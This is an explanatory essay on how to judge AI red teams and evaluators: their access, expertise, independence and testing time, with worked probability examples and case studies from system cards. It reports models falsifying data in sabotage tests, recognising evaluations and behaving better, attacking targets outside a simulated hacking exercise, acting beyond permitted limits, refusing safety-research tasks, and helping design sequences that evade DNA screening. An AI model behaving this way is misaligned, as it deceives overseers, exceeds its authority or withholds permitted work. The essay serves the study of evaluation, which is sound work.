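# Grading the competence, access and independence of AI red teams

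## What does an AI red team's report show, and why does its worth depend on the team?

An AI red team is a group of people, or of AI systems that people direct, who try to make an AI model show a dangerous ability, a bad behaviour or a failure of its safeguards. The name comes from military and computer-security exercises in which one side plays the attacker. The target is usually a large model that its developer, the company that built it, will soon release. Testers worry most about help with biological weapons, hacking, and unrequested conduct such as deceiving users or sabotaging their work. The team reports its findings, and people who took no part in the testing (executives weighing a release, officials, customers) treat the report as evidence about risk. Few of them could repeat the tests, so they have to judge the findings partly by judging the team.

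### Who tests, and what they can reach

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which Victoria Westerhoff described the internal red team she led at Microsoft. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said her company recruited outside experts to look for new risks, arranged assessments by specialists such as the government AI safety institutes, and supported independent research on better tests. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the organisation Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

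An outside evaluator is a person or organisation, not employed by the developer, that tests its models or reviews its practices. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) works on the science of testing AI systems, and SecureBio, also a nonprofit, works on biological risks. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage. Irregular tests a model's skill at hacking, and Gray Swan tests its resistance to attack. Among government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) plays a large part. The field remains small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide. A recent variant is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff.

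How much a red team can see and change varies considerably between engagements. With black-box access, the team can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal data, such as the probabilities behind each output, or limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on chosen data). White-box access lets the team inspect and alter the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set during training). A developer that won't share certain evidence may instead offer an attestation, a formal statement that something is true.

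The model under test may also differ from the one the public will use. Testers often work on a checkpoint, a saved version from some point in training. Sometimes they use a helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals hide what the model could have done. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The testing window, from the evaluator's first access to the date its findings are due, limits how much elicitation a team can do.

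### From a test to a release decision

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a fair example of a red team's report. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship model of June 2026. SecureBio's staff had access to several checkpoints of it, with OpenAI's biological content filters off, and to a helpful-only version of the launch candidate. They ran four sets of difficult biology questions and compared the model's scores with those of PhD-level experts. On one set, which covered knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, the model scored 68%, about nine points above its predecessor. Three more tests required it to plan and carry out work with tools, such as rebuilding a published biological AI system from its paper. SecureBio's scientists then questioned the model by hand. After the limited release, they tested the safeguards and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk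 prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best performers, and responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones.

A single report can include both claims about what a model can do and claims about how well its safeguards work, but readers learn little about one from the other.

Developers publish much of this material in a system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model that followed Sol, includes findings from AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan as well as OpenAI's own. Such cards can give little detail about how evaluators reached their results, as NPR notes, so some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites.

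Developers use thresholds to turn the findings into decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members' internal teams usually start by assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside tests can support either stage. In Astra's case the relevant threshold was "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's definition covers a model that can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or one that can devise and execute new kinds of attack when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI itself concluded that Astra met the threshold, using public and private benchmarks, trials by its own experts and Irregular's tests as evidence. It tightened the model's isolation, encrypted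 its checkpoints and extended its monitoring.

### Findings and failures to find

One of the trials behind that determination shows that some results require little trust in the red team. OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in, without giving it any advice. After 29 hours, the model had a working chain of exploits. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some protections of the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can run the exploit themselves and confirm that it works, even if they think the team was careless or biased. Judging whether the demonstration matches the claim still takes expertise, as the missing protections in the first build show.

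A null result, a report that the team looked for a hazard and did not find it, gives the reader nothing comparable to check, only the testers' word and a description of their search. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that finding a capability sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but failing to find one sets no upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything the model can do.

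The main example is old by the field's standards, but the effect is large. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in software, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common class of memory error. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a better scaffold, meaning better tools and a better procedure for using them. The figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and to 100% with several. A reader who took the original 5% as a measure of the model's ability would have been misled by the first team's weaker scaffold.

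Refusals can produce the same error. In one SecureBio task, the model tries to design genetic sequences that get past the screening tools of commercial DNA suppliers. The launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused outright. The helpful-only version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the task, with a method that works but would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out. A team with access only to the launch candidate could have reported truthfully that the model gave no help, and a careless reader could have concluded that the model was unable to help.

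*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's view that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a layman build a weapon. This view is more compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's than it first appears. Righetti is right when the test is much easier than the harmful act. But if the model failed because it refused, or because nobody gave it suitable tools, the failure is not reassuring, and whether that happened depends on the team. A pass shows that the model has the ability the test measured, but not whether that ability is enough to cause the harm.

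AISI has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

Null results can still be useful. Barnett and Thiergart's standard for misuse by people is that a team must be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do, which a team could in principle achieve. A team with a helpful-only model and permission to fine-tune it has an advantage over a criminal who has neither, as long as nobody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state. They also judged in 2024 that existing tests very likely missed important threats. The standard is less useful for a model that acts on its own aims, because such a model might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

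### When a finding is a false alarm

A demonstration is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it tends to do unasked. To test a tendency, evaluators usually build a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to misbehave, and the scenario itself can help cause the misbehavior. *Scheming* is the field's word for an AI system covertly pursuing aims that its users or developers do not share. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, who work at AISI, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a firm theory, and the paper urges scheming researchers to avoid the same mistakes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that an experiment may show only that a model can scheme when a prompt pushes it to, which is a finding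 about ability.

AISI's own work on Astra shows how hard such results are to interpret. The institute placed the model in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response from the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by preparing malicious contributions to open-source software under invented identities. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500, so Astra may have interpreted a vague instruction broadly. Astra also often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation. AISI said in OpenAI's card that the runs would be much weaker evidence of Astra's conduct in the real world if it attacked only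 when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation.

Dismissing the finding on that ground would be rash. AISI modelled the test on recent cases in which AI systems had attacked real open-source repositories. It also noted earlier incidents in which models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then acted outside their permitted limits. Separately, AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its own routine cyber tests. It concluded only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", which an observation can support without any theory of the model's motives.

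A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it otherwise would, producing a false null result. Apollo ran a near-final version of Astra through six scenarios designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed, Astra wrote that it was probably under evaluation. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing window, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

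Evaluators have begun to measure the problem. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute's researchers collected records of their colleagues' everyday use of a coding agent and ran those ordinary tasks through the testing software alongside the test scenarios. This let them distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surrounding software. A report on tendencies deserves more credit if it includes such a comparison, whatever it finds.

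### The arithmetic of a null result

A short calculation shows how much a null result should reassure. It needs three quantities. The first, p, is the prior, the chance that the hazard is present as a reader would judge it before the test. The detection probability, d, is the chance that this team, under its actual conditions, finds a hazard that is present. The reporting probability, r, is the chance that a hazard the team has found reaches the reader of its report. Leave false alarms aside for the moment, so that a team never reports a hazard that is absent. If no finding is reported, the chance that the hazard is present all the same is

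p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + 1 − p].

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have the hazard (p = 20%). A team with d = 0.9 finds it in 180 of them. If every finding reaches the reader (r = 1), 20 hazardous models pass without a warning, along with the 800 harmless ones. A model without a warning has a 20 in 820 chance, or about 2.4%, of being hazardous. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker search and for a good search with poor reporting. All the values are illustrative; nobody has measured them for a real team.

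| Detection probability d | Reporting probability r | Hazardous models with no warning, out of 200 | Chance that the hazard is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 20 | about 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 140 | about 14.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 110 | about 12.1% |

A weak team's null result barely lowers the reader's estimate from the starting 20%. A null result from an excellent team is scarcely more informative if its findings have only an even chance of getting out. Skill cannot make up for this, since with r at 0.5, even a team that never misses anything (d = 1) leaves a chance of 11.1%. A reader who sees a clean report cannot tell whether d or r was low, because only their product, dr, enters the formula.

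False alarms make a reported hazard less certain. Suppose the same strong team, with full reporting, also raises an alarm for one harmless model in ten. Among the 1,000 models, it then reports 180 real hazards and 80 false ones, so a reported hazard is real about 69% of the time. This correction hardly matters for a working exploit, where the false-alarm rate is close to zero, but it may matter a great deal for a contrived scenario about a model's motives.

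### What the team contributes to each factor

Expertise, time, computing power and access affect mainly d. An expert tries things that would not occur to a novice. More time and computing power allow more attempts, and deeper access removes obstacles such as refusals. The value of d is specific to the team, the hazard and the test conditions, so a group may have a high d for hacking skills and a low one for sabotage. For a hazard that nobody thought to look for, d is zero and the null result should not change the reader's prior. AISI gave a similar warning about its work on Astra, noting that it had tested a small range of undesired behaviours and might have missed others. Neither AISI nor Apollo included a figure for d in its caveats, so the reader has to estimate it from the description of the search.

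Independence mainly affects r. A developer may have the right to keep findings confidential, or may summarise them in its own words, and an evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill may soften them without being asked. SecureBio lets developers review its reports before publication to mark confidential business information, but does not let them remove unfavourable results. It also says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Terms like these are worth looking for because they are among the few visible signs of r.

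Independence also affects which questions a team asks. A developer that sets the scope of a test can exclude a hazard without suppressing any findings. Every result then reaches the reader, so r is 1, but d is zero for the omitted hazard.

### Why a second team may add little

A second null result adds evidence if the second team would catch some of what the first one misses. Take two teams, each with d = 0.6 and full reporting, and the same prior of 20%. If their misses are independent, the first team misses 80 of the 200 hazardous models and both teams miss 32, so two null results lower the chance that the hazard is present to about 3.8%. If both teams use the same methods and so miss the same models, both miss all 80, and the chance stays at 9.1%, as it was after the first null result. These numbers too are illustrative, and real pairs of teams fall somewhere in between.

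The Frontier Model Forum draws a related distinction between confirming a developer's tests and testing its claims by other methods. Replication, in which an outsider runs the same tests again with the same prompts and scoring, can expose coding errors, biased scoring and results that depend on a small change of wording, but it cannot find hazards that the method doesn't cover. In an example from the Astra card, OpenAI ran a set of virology questions that SecureBio had written and reported a score of 55.8%. SecureBio's own run gave 57.8% after it left out the questions that the model refused. The agreement is good evidence that both ran the test properly, but the second run adds almost nothing about hazards that the questions don't cover.

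Two red teams can share blind spots even when they use different methods, because they may receive the same checkpoint, meet the same refusals, or follow the same advice from the developer on how to get the best out of the model. A reader counting the outside evaluators in a system card should ask what each of them did differently.

### METR and the audit that was not one

Early outside testing of AI models shows how easily readers can give a report more weight than the testers claimed for it. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center early access to GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. The center's evaluations team, which later became METR, also did early work on Anthropic's Claude. After some people came to regard METR as an auditor of these models, it published a clarification saying that they should not consider it to have audited either one. METR described the work as informal pilots of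 what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and said it had not provided meaningful oversight.

Its reasons bear on both d and r. The testers had several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them, and they never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI stated this in its system card, adding that the final model had a longer context length and better problem-solving, both relevant to the limits on the earlier versions' power-seeking abilities. A reliable judgment would need new experiments on the released model, with fine-tuning by the testers themselves. On reporting, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement. It had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and nobody had formally committed to letting the results inform the decision to deploy.

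The document that readers were citing therefore included the caveat about access from the start. METR said that it wanted third-party evaluators to have formal arrangements and guaranteed access, and that it did not yet have these itself.

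## How does the testers' expertise affect what they find?

A team that can't recognise a dangerous answer from a model gains little from formal guarantees of access. Testing a model takes several kinds of competence, and a person can have one without the others, so calling the testers "experts" doesn't show that they have all of them.

### Four kinds of competence

A tester who understands the hazard can judge whether an answer would help somebody do harm. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its early models. Some of them asked for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine, and then rated their own success. The researchers did not know whether these people understood explosives or chemistry well enough to judge the answers. A tester who doesn't may report a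 useless recipe as a danger, or overlook a workable one. Lack of expertise also narrows the range of attacks that testers try. The models had learned partly from Python code, yet the researchers saw no attacks that involved writing code, and they thought that more testers with specialist knowledge might have tried some.

People who lack skill in elicitation underestimate the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and access to several leading 2025 models. On a molecular biology test, the novices answered 25.3% of the questions correctly with this help, while a model working alone answered 49.2% correctly. Anyone who judged the model by the novices' scores would have put its knowledge at about half the true level.

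Skill in experimental design and statistics keeps a team from mistaking a flaw in its test for a property of the model. The same study includes an example. On a long virology task, novices scored 53.4% with the models and 58.2% without them, which would suggest that the models didn't help. But the researchers suspect that they hid the benefit by giving every participant the published paper on which the task was based, so nobody had to search for it. They also acknowledge accidentally leaving a required section out of the participants' instructions.

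Finally, a team needs to know the languages and settings in which people will use the model, or it will miss failures that occur only there. OpenAI's testers of GPT-4o, a model that converses by voice, spoke in a wide range of voices and accents. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company used their recordings to build tests of whether the model performed and refused properly across different voices. A team whose members all spoke alike could not have supplied such varied recordings, and might not have noticed the gap.

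### Studies that compare testers

Few later projects have described their testers as fully as Anthropic's did. The company recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through the piecework site Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. They made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from models of three sizes with various safeguards. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the headcount overstates how many people did most of the work.

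That 80% counts all attempts, successful or not. To measure skill, Ganguli and colleagues separately estimated how harmful the replies each person obtained tended to be, and found that some people were much more effective than others. Making many attempts did not guarantee quality, as some workers kept reusing one template, which earned them more per hour but produced poor data.

The success rate also depended on who was judging. Three reviewers read a sample of 1,000 conversations and rated how far each attack had succeeded. Agreement among the reviewers and the original tester had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), which rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Anthropic staff who tested the models informally found successful types of attack that did not appear in the crowdworkers' data. This suggests that familiarity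 with a model can matter more than the number of attempts, although nobody controlled for the time each group spent.

Automated testers now do much of the repetitive work. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares automated and manual attacks on the same challenges. Automated attacks succeeded more often on most challenges, especially those that required systematic exploration or pattern matching. People sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning. The figures come from users' sessions, so some of automation's advantage may be due to differences between the people who automate and those who don't.

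An automated attacker's results still depend on the instructions a person gives it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, kept the attacking model and its method fixed and changed only the instructions. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three types of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For each version they generated 100 attacks and tried each attack on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Instructions that named either a broad type of harm or one very specific harm led to more successes than those in between. Instructions that included examples had a higher success rate, while those that explicitly defined the harm had a lower one. The attackers were all AI systems, so the size of these effects in people is unknown. Still, if two human teams receive different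 instructions, a reader can't safely attribute the difference in their results to expertise.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to comparing experts with laypeople, though their participants answered biology questions and did not look for hazards. Over two months, ten novices with no scientific background answered written questions, using AI models for one task and only the internet for the next. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts who had the internet but no models scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, compared with 31.0% for the experts. In molecular biology, the experts still scored higher, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

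Ten people is a small group, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The study is therefore weak evidence that a red team can replace its virologist with a layperson using a chatbot. A tester who relies on one model's knowledge to judge another may also adopt the first model's mistakes, particularly if both models learned from similar material.

For some questions, though, laypeople are the right testers. Of the participants who had models, 89.6% did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. The same result from a virologist would have been less convincing, because the worry was that people without training would get help. Some participants had experience testing or prompting models, so the group was not typical of the public.

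None of these studies gives experts and laypeople the same model, instructions and time, and then counts the real hazards each group finds. The evidence supports the claim that testers differ a great deal, but without such a comparison it doesn't show how much a particular qualification raises the chance of finding a hazard.

### How narrow expertise is

The Virology Capabilities Test also shows that a broad credential guarantees little. Götting and colleagues, who published the test in 2025, compared models with virologists on questions from the virologists' own sub-areas. The virologists averaged 22.2% on these questions, and Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model outperformed 94% of them.

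The virologists' average score of 22.2% is compatible with a good deal of knowledge, because the marking is strict. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and a person must identify every correct one to earn the mark. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. On a question with seven statements, the chance of getting them all right is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. The marking resembles a red team's work in that a tester who has to decide whether a model's laboratory procedure would work must judge every step correctly, since a single wrong step can make it fail.

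The test on human pathogens had a similar design. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, SecureBio says that a score of 31% exceeds the median of expert biologists who answered questions matched to their fields. The report warns that this figure does not describe how anyone would score on the full set of questions. The experts would presumably do worse on questions outside their fields.

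"Biology expert" is too broad a label to tell a reader much. A virologist may be a poor judge of questions about a related group of viruses, and a biologist who has always worked with computer models may never have had to fix a failing experiment. It is more useful to know whether the tester has done the particular kind of work the AI model is supposed to help with.

Combining several experts helps to some extent. For *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked 19 scientists with doctorates how to fix common laboratory procedures that contained serious mistakes. It used the 108 questions from FutureHouse's ProtocolQA dataset, changed from multiple choice to short answer. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus scored 54%. As with two separate teams, the gain comes from people who make different mistakes, so varied specialists are better than several people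 from the same laboratory.

### Judging a model that knows more than the tester

If a model outperforms nearly all specialists in their own areas, few people can judge its answers. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI anticipated this problem in 2024, writing that people would need more knowledge to judge an output's risk correctly as models improved. By 2026, Zhang and colleagues believed that even experts were reaching the point where they could no longer reliably evaluate the models.

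Such a tester may mistake a fluent but wrong answer for dangerous help, or a correct but unfamiliar one for an error. The second mistake is more serious because it leads the tester to report no hazard when there is one. The novices' scores suggest that something like this happens. They often did worse with a model than the model did alone, and Zhang and colleagues think this may be partly because the novices trusted it too little. Participants with models were also overconfident, scoring only about 45% on average when they said they were 100% sure of an answer.

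One remedy is to have experts write the answer key before the test, as was done for these biology benchmarks. The tester then only needs to compare the model's answers with the key. This works well for multiple-choice questions but less well for open-ended plans, where a model may find a sound approach that the experts never considered. Another remedy is to try the answer out. A tester can see that GPT-6 Astra's browser exploit runs without being a better hacker than the model. Testers can rarely do this in biology, because carrying out a dangerous procedure to test it would itself be dangerous.

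Some teams use another model as the judge. Feffer and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in their experiment. But readers then need to know how good the judge is, and someone must still check a sample of its verdicts.

### How developers choose and describe their testers

OpenAI's 2024 paper describes how a developer assembles a red team. The developer's staff first decide which risks to examine, based on early test results, known problems and the model's expected uses. They then look for people with matching expertise. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, it looked for people with experience of misinformation and bias. The paper recommends variety in profession, education, age, location and language, and says that outside testers may later widen the areas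 of testing.

This is a sensible procedure, but it means the developer's first guess about the risks also determines which experts join the team. The team may therefore include nobody who would recognise a hazard that the developer's staff did not expect.

Once the work is over, developers can decide how much to say about the testers' backgrounds, which Ahmad and colleagues list among the things that a developer "might choose to disclose". Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which some stated no required expertise, some called for crowdworkers and others called for licensed professionals. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Suh, 2025) describes a similar range in the workforce, from dedicated professionals and specialists in fields such as medicine to staff of outsourcing firms and gig workers, so a phrase like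 "external red teamers" could refer to any of them.

Even the better descriptions leave gaps. The gpt-oss card says that OpenAI compared its models with 19 people who held doctorates and had each spent more than a year in a laboratory. That is more informative than "experts", but a year is not long, and the doctorates could be in many different specialities. The Beam report, from 2026, says that the pathogen questions went to people in the matching fields. Both documents describe the people who supplied the human scores in these passages, but not whoever prompted the model, whose skill in elicitation affects the model's score just as much. When a card names an outside organisation, as the GPT-6 Astra card does, the reader can look up its specialism and earlier reports, though that doesn't identify the people who did the work.

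Readers would most like to know how often these testers have found hazards that were there, and how often they have missed them. Degrees and years of experience are substitutes for that record. Readers also need the testers' instructions, especially when the testers found nothing, because a reader who doesn't know what they had to look for can't tell what they failed to find. Feffer and colleagues argue that results can't be interpreted without the instructions, which is nearly right for a null result but goes too far for a working exploit.

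### What banks must ask of their testers

Financial regulators in the European Union have already written down what a competent red team is. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called DORA, deals with the resilience of banks and other financial firms to computer failures and attacks. Some of these firms have to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a hired team imitates real attackers against the systems that the firm is using at the time. Article 27 governs who may do it. As The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.27* summarises the conditions, testers must

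- have an excellent reputation and suit the task;
- possess the necessary skills and organisation, including expertise in red teaming, in breaking into systems and in threat intelligence (the study of likely attackers);
- have a certificate from an accreditation body in an EU country, or abide by a formal ethical code;
- show, through an audit report or other independent assurance, that they manage the test's risks properly;
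- carry indemnity insurance that pays out even for their own negligence or misconduct.

The conditions apply to a firm's own staff as well as to outsiders.

TIBER-EU is the European Central Bank's framework for these tests. Its *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) calls for a red-team company to provide at least five references from earlier assignments. The team must have a manager with five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each, and these three must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments between them. The company also provides an up-to-date CV for every member. A 2025 regulation, reproduced on the legal website Springlex (2025), makes the five references a legal requirement for outside testers. A separate team studies who might attack the bank and how, and its manager also needs five years' experience.

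The ECB is wary of testers' certificates and advises banks to check whether the exam included technical tasks or only multiple-choice questions, whether anyone supervised it, and whether the answers are easy to find online. It recommends no particular certificate, because the available ones keep changing, and tells banks to talk to the testers to find out what they know. It also urges banks to change provider for every test, because a new provider brings different methods.

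References and CVs would be easy to adopt for AI red teams. They cost almost nothing and would fill several gaps in system cards. A developer that feared for its testers' safety could publish a short account of each tester's field and earlier work without giving names.

A requirement for years of experience is harder to apply to AI red teams. OpenAI has brought in outside red teams only since the launch of DALL-E 2 in 2022, so a rule requiring five years of testing AI models would exclude almost everybody. It would also reward experience with the models of 2022, which is poor preparation for testing systems that work on their own for hours. It makes more sense to assess each kind of competence separately. A team can reasonably be expected to include someone with five years in virology or network intrusion, since those professions are old enough. For elicitation, a handful of recent tests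 on comparable models would be better evidence of skill than a long career.

Insurance and audits help protect the client from harm the testers might cause. A bank's testers work on live systems and might break something or leak confidential data, and the ECB says it made its requirements strict partly to reduce these risks. An AI developer that gives outsiders an unreleased model has similar worries, so it may well want the same assurances. But they hardly affect the detection probability, so they are not evidence that the team is good at finding hazards.

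Under TIBER-EU, a test manager from the supervising authority can stop a bank from hiring a red team that doesn't meet the requirements. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also sets qualifications for evaluators, but in most AI tests the developer alone decides who is qualified.

### Would credentials keep out capable newcomers?

One objection to strict expertise requirements is that the field is too young for them. Anthropic did not know what expertise its crowdworkers had, yet some of them were particularly effective, and Suh notes that crowdworkers who start with little expertise can gain it over time. Strict requirements would favour established companies and people with doctorates, some of whom may be mediocre at eliciting a model's capabilities.

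The financial rules leave some room for newcomers. TIBER-EU counts the core team's earlier assignments together, so a tester with few of them can work alongside colleagues with many. In exceptional cases, a bank may hire a team that misses some of the minimum requirements, if it takes measures to reduce the resulting risk and the test manager accepts them. The thresholds also differ between tests. For ART, a related test, the Dutch central bank (DNB) asks that the manager responsible for threat intelligence have "ideally three years" of experience, while TIBER-EU requires five. AI evaluators could also let newcomers qualify through a practical trial, in which candidates have to find a hazard that the evaluators already know is in a model. Such a trial would come much closer to measuring the detection probability than any certificate does.

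Testers' credentials matter mainly when they report finding nothing. A developer can accept a working exploit from an unknown student but still ask for a record of earlier work, or success in a trial, before relying on the same student's report that they found no exploits.

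## What is lost when time, staff or computing power is short?

A team with the right specialists and a good record can still miss a hazard if it has too little time, staff or computing power. Outside evaluators mostly test a model shortly before its release, and developers don't always publish how long the testing lasted.

### The record of testing windows

For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack writer miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect published testing periods from system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The list runs to April 2026. Its figures for Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The other rows below rely on miclchen's quotations, and miclchen advises consulting the original documents for verified figures. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a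 government body that tests models.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Published period | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI's count and METR's count |
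| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Evaluation work; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | Evaluation work; access began seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Evaluation work; preliminary findings after ten days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Testing |
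| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Red-teaming in biology and in hacking |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing of two checkpoints |

An evaluator that gets a model seven days before launch has fewer than seven days to test it, because it also has to write up its findings in time for somebody to read them. CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week and spent at least two or three days of it red-teaming. The table may not be typical of the industry, because many other models had outside tests whose length nobody published.

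In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers complain that they now get far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table only partly supports this. METR had six days for o1-preview in 2024 but three weeks for GPT-5 a year later. AISI's time fell from eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 to three working days for its successor, but two releases are too few to show a trend. None of the test periods reached the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most such work.

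### Three evaluators and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Before the release, AISI had three working days with an early snapshot, which it spent mainly testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as an assistant inside an AI company. AISI found no sabotage in its set of tasks. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. It mentioned being under evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of the older models.

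AISI probably got this much done because it already had the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which came out two months later, describes a method with the same setting and applies it to four models. A team that already has such scenarios can run a new model through them and compare its scores with those of earlier models. AISI later told Anthropic that its findings seemed to hold for the final model, which removes one worry about testing an early snapshot. AISI's other caveats remain. The model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it, and AISI tried only a limited number of scenarios.

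Apollo Research had to stop earlier. It received early checkpoints on 24 and 26 January. The first arrived 12 days before the release, though according to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a long time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary written with Anthropic, it told readers not to treat the tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

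Apollo told readers, in effect, that its chance of detecting egregious misalignment was too low for its result to change anyone's mind. It could truthfully have written that it had found none, and many readers would then have counted this as a second clean result beside AISI's. An evaluator willing to admit such a limit when testing one model deserves more credit when it reports a null result on another.

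AISI and Apollo tested nominally the same model, Opus 4.6, but found different levels of suspicion that it was being tested. AISI's low figure may understate that suspicion, because the model could recognise tests without mentioning them. When AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either older model. Building scenarios that such a model can't recognise as tests is slow, and Apollo did not have time to do it.

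CAISI's week on hacking went better. Its testers ran the model on hundreds of challenges and had it help human specialists with real tasks, using tens of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). They found previously unknown flaws in open-source and proprietary software, which CAISI planned to report to the maintainers. The card describes what the testers looked into during CAISI's week on biology but gives no result.

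### What a short window removes

A team with only a few days mostly runs the tests it already has. It cuts new tests first, and surprises often come from those. In a small pilot, Anthropic's staff had Opus 4.6 operate a simulated desktop with ordinary office programs, and they saw some kinds of cooperation with misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only tests. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same pilot, so the weakness was apparently also present when Anthropic released that model.

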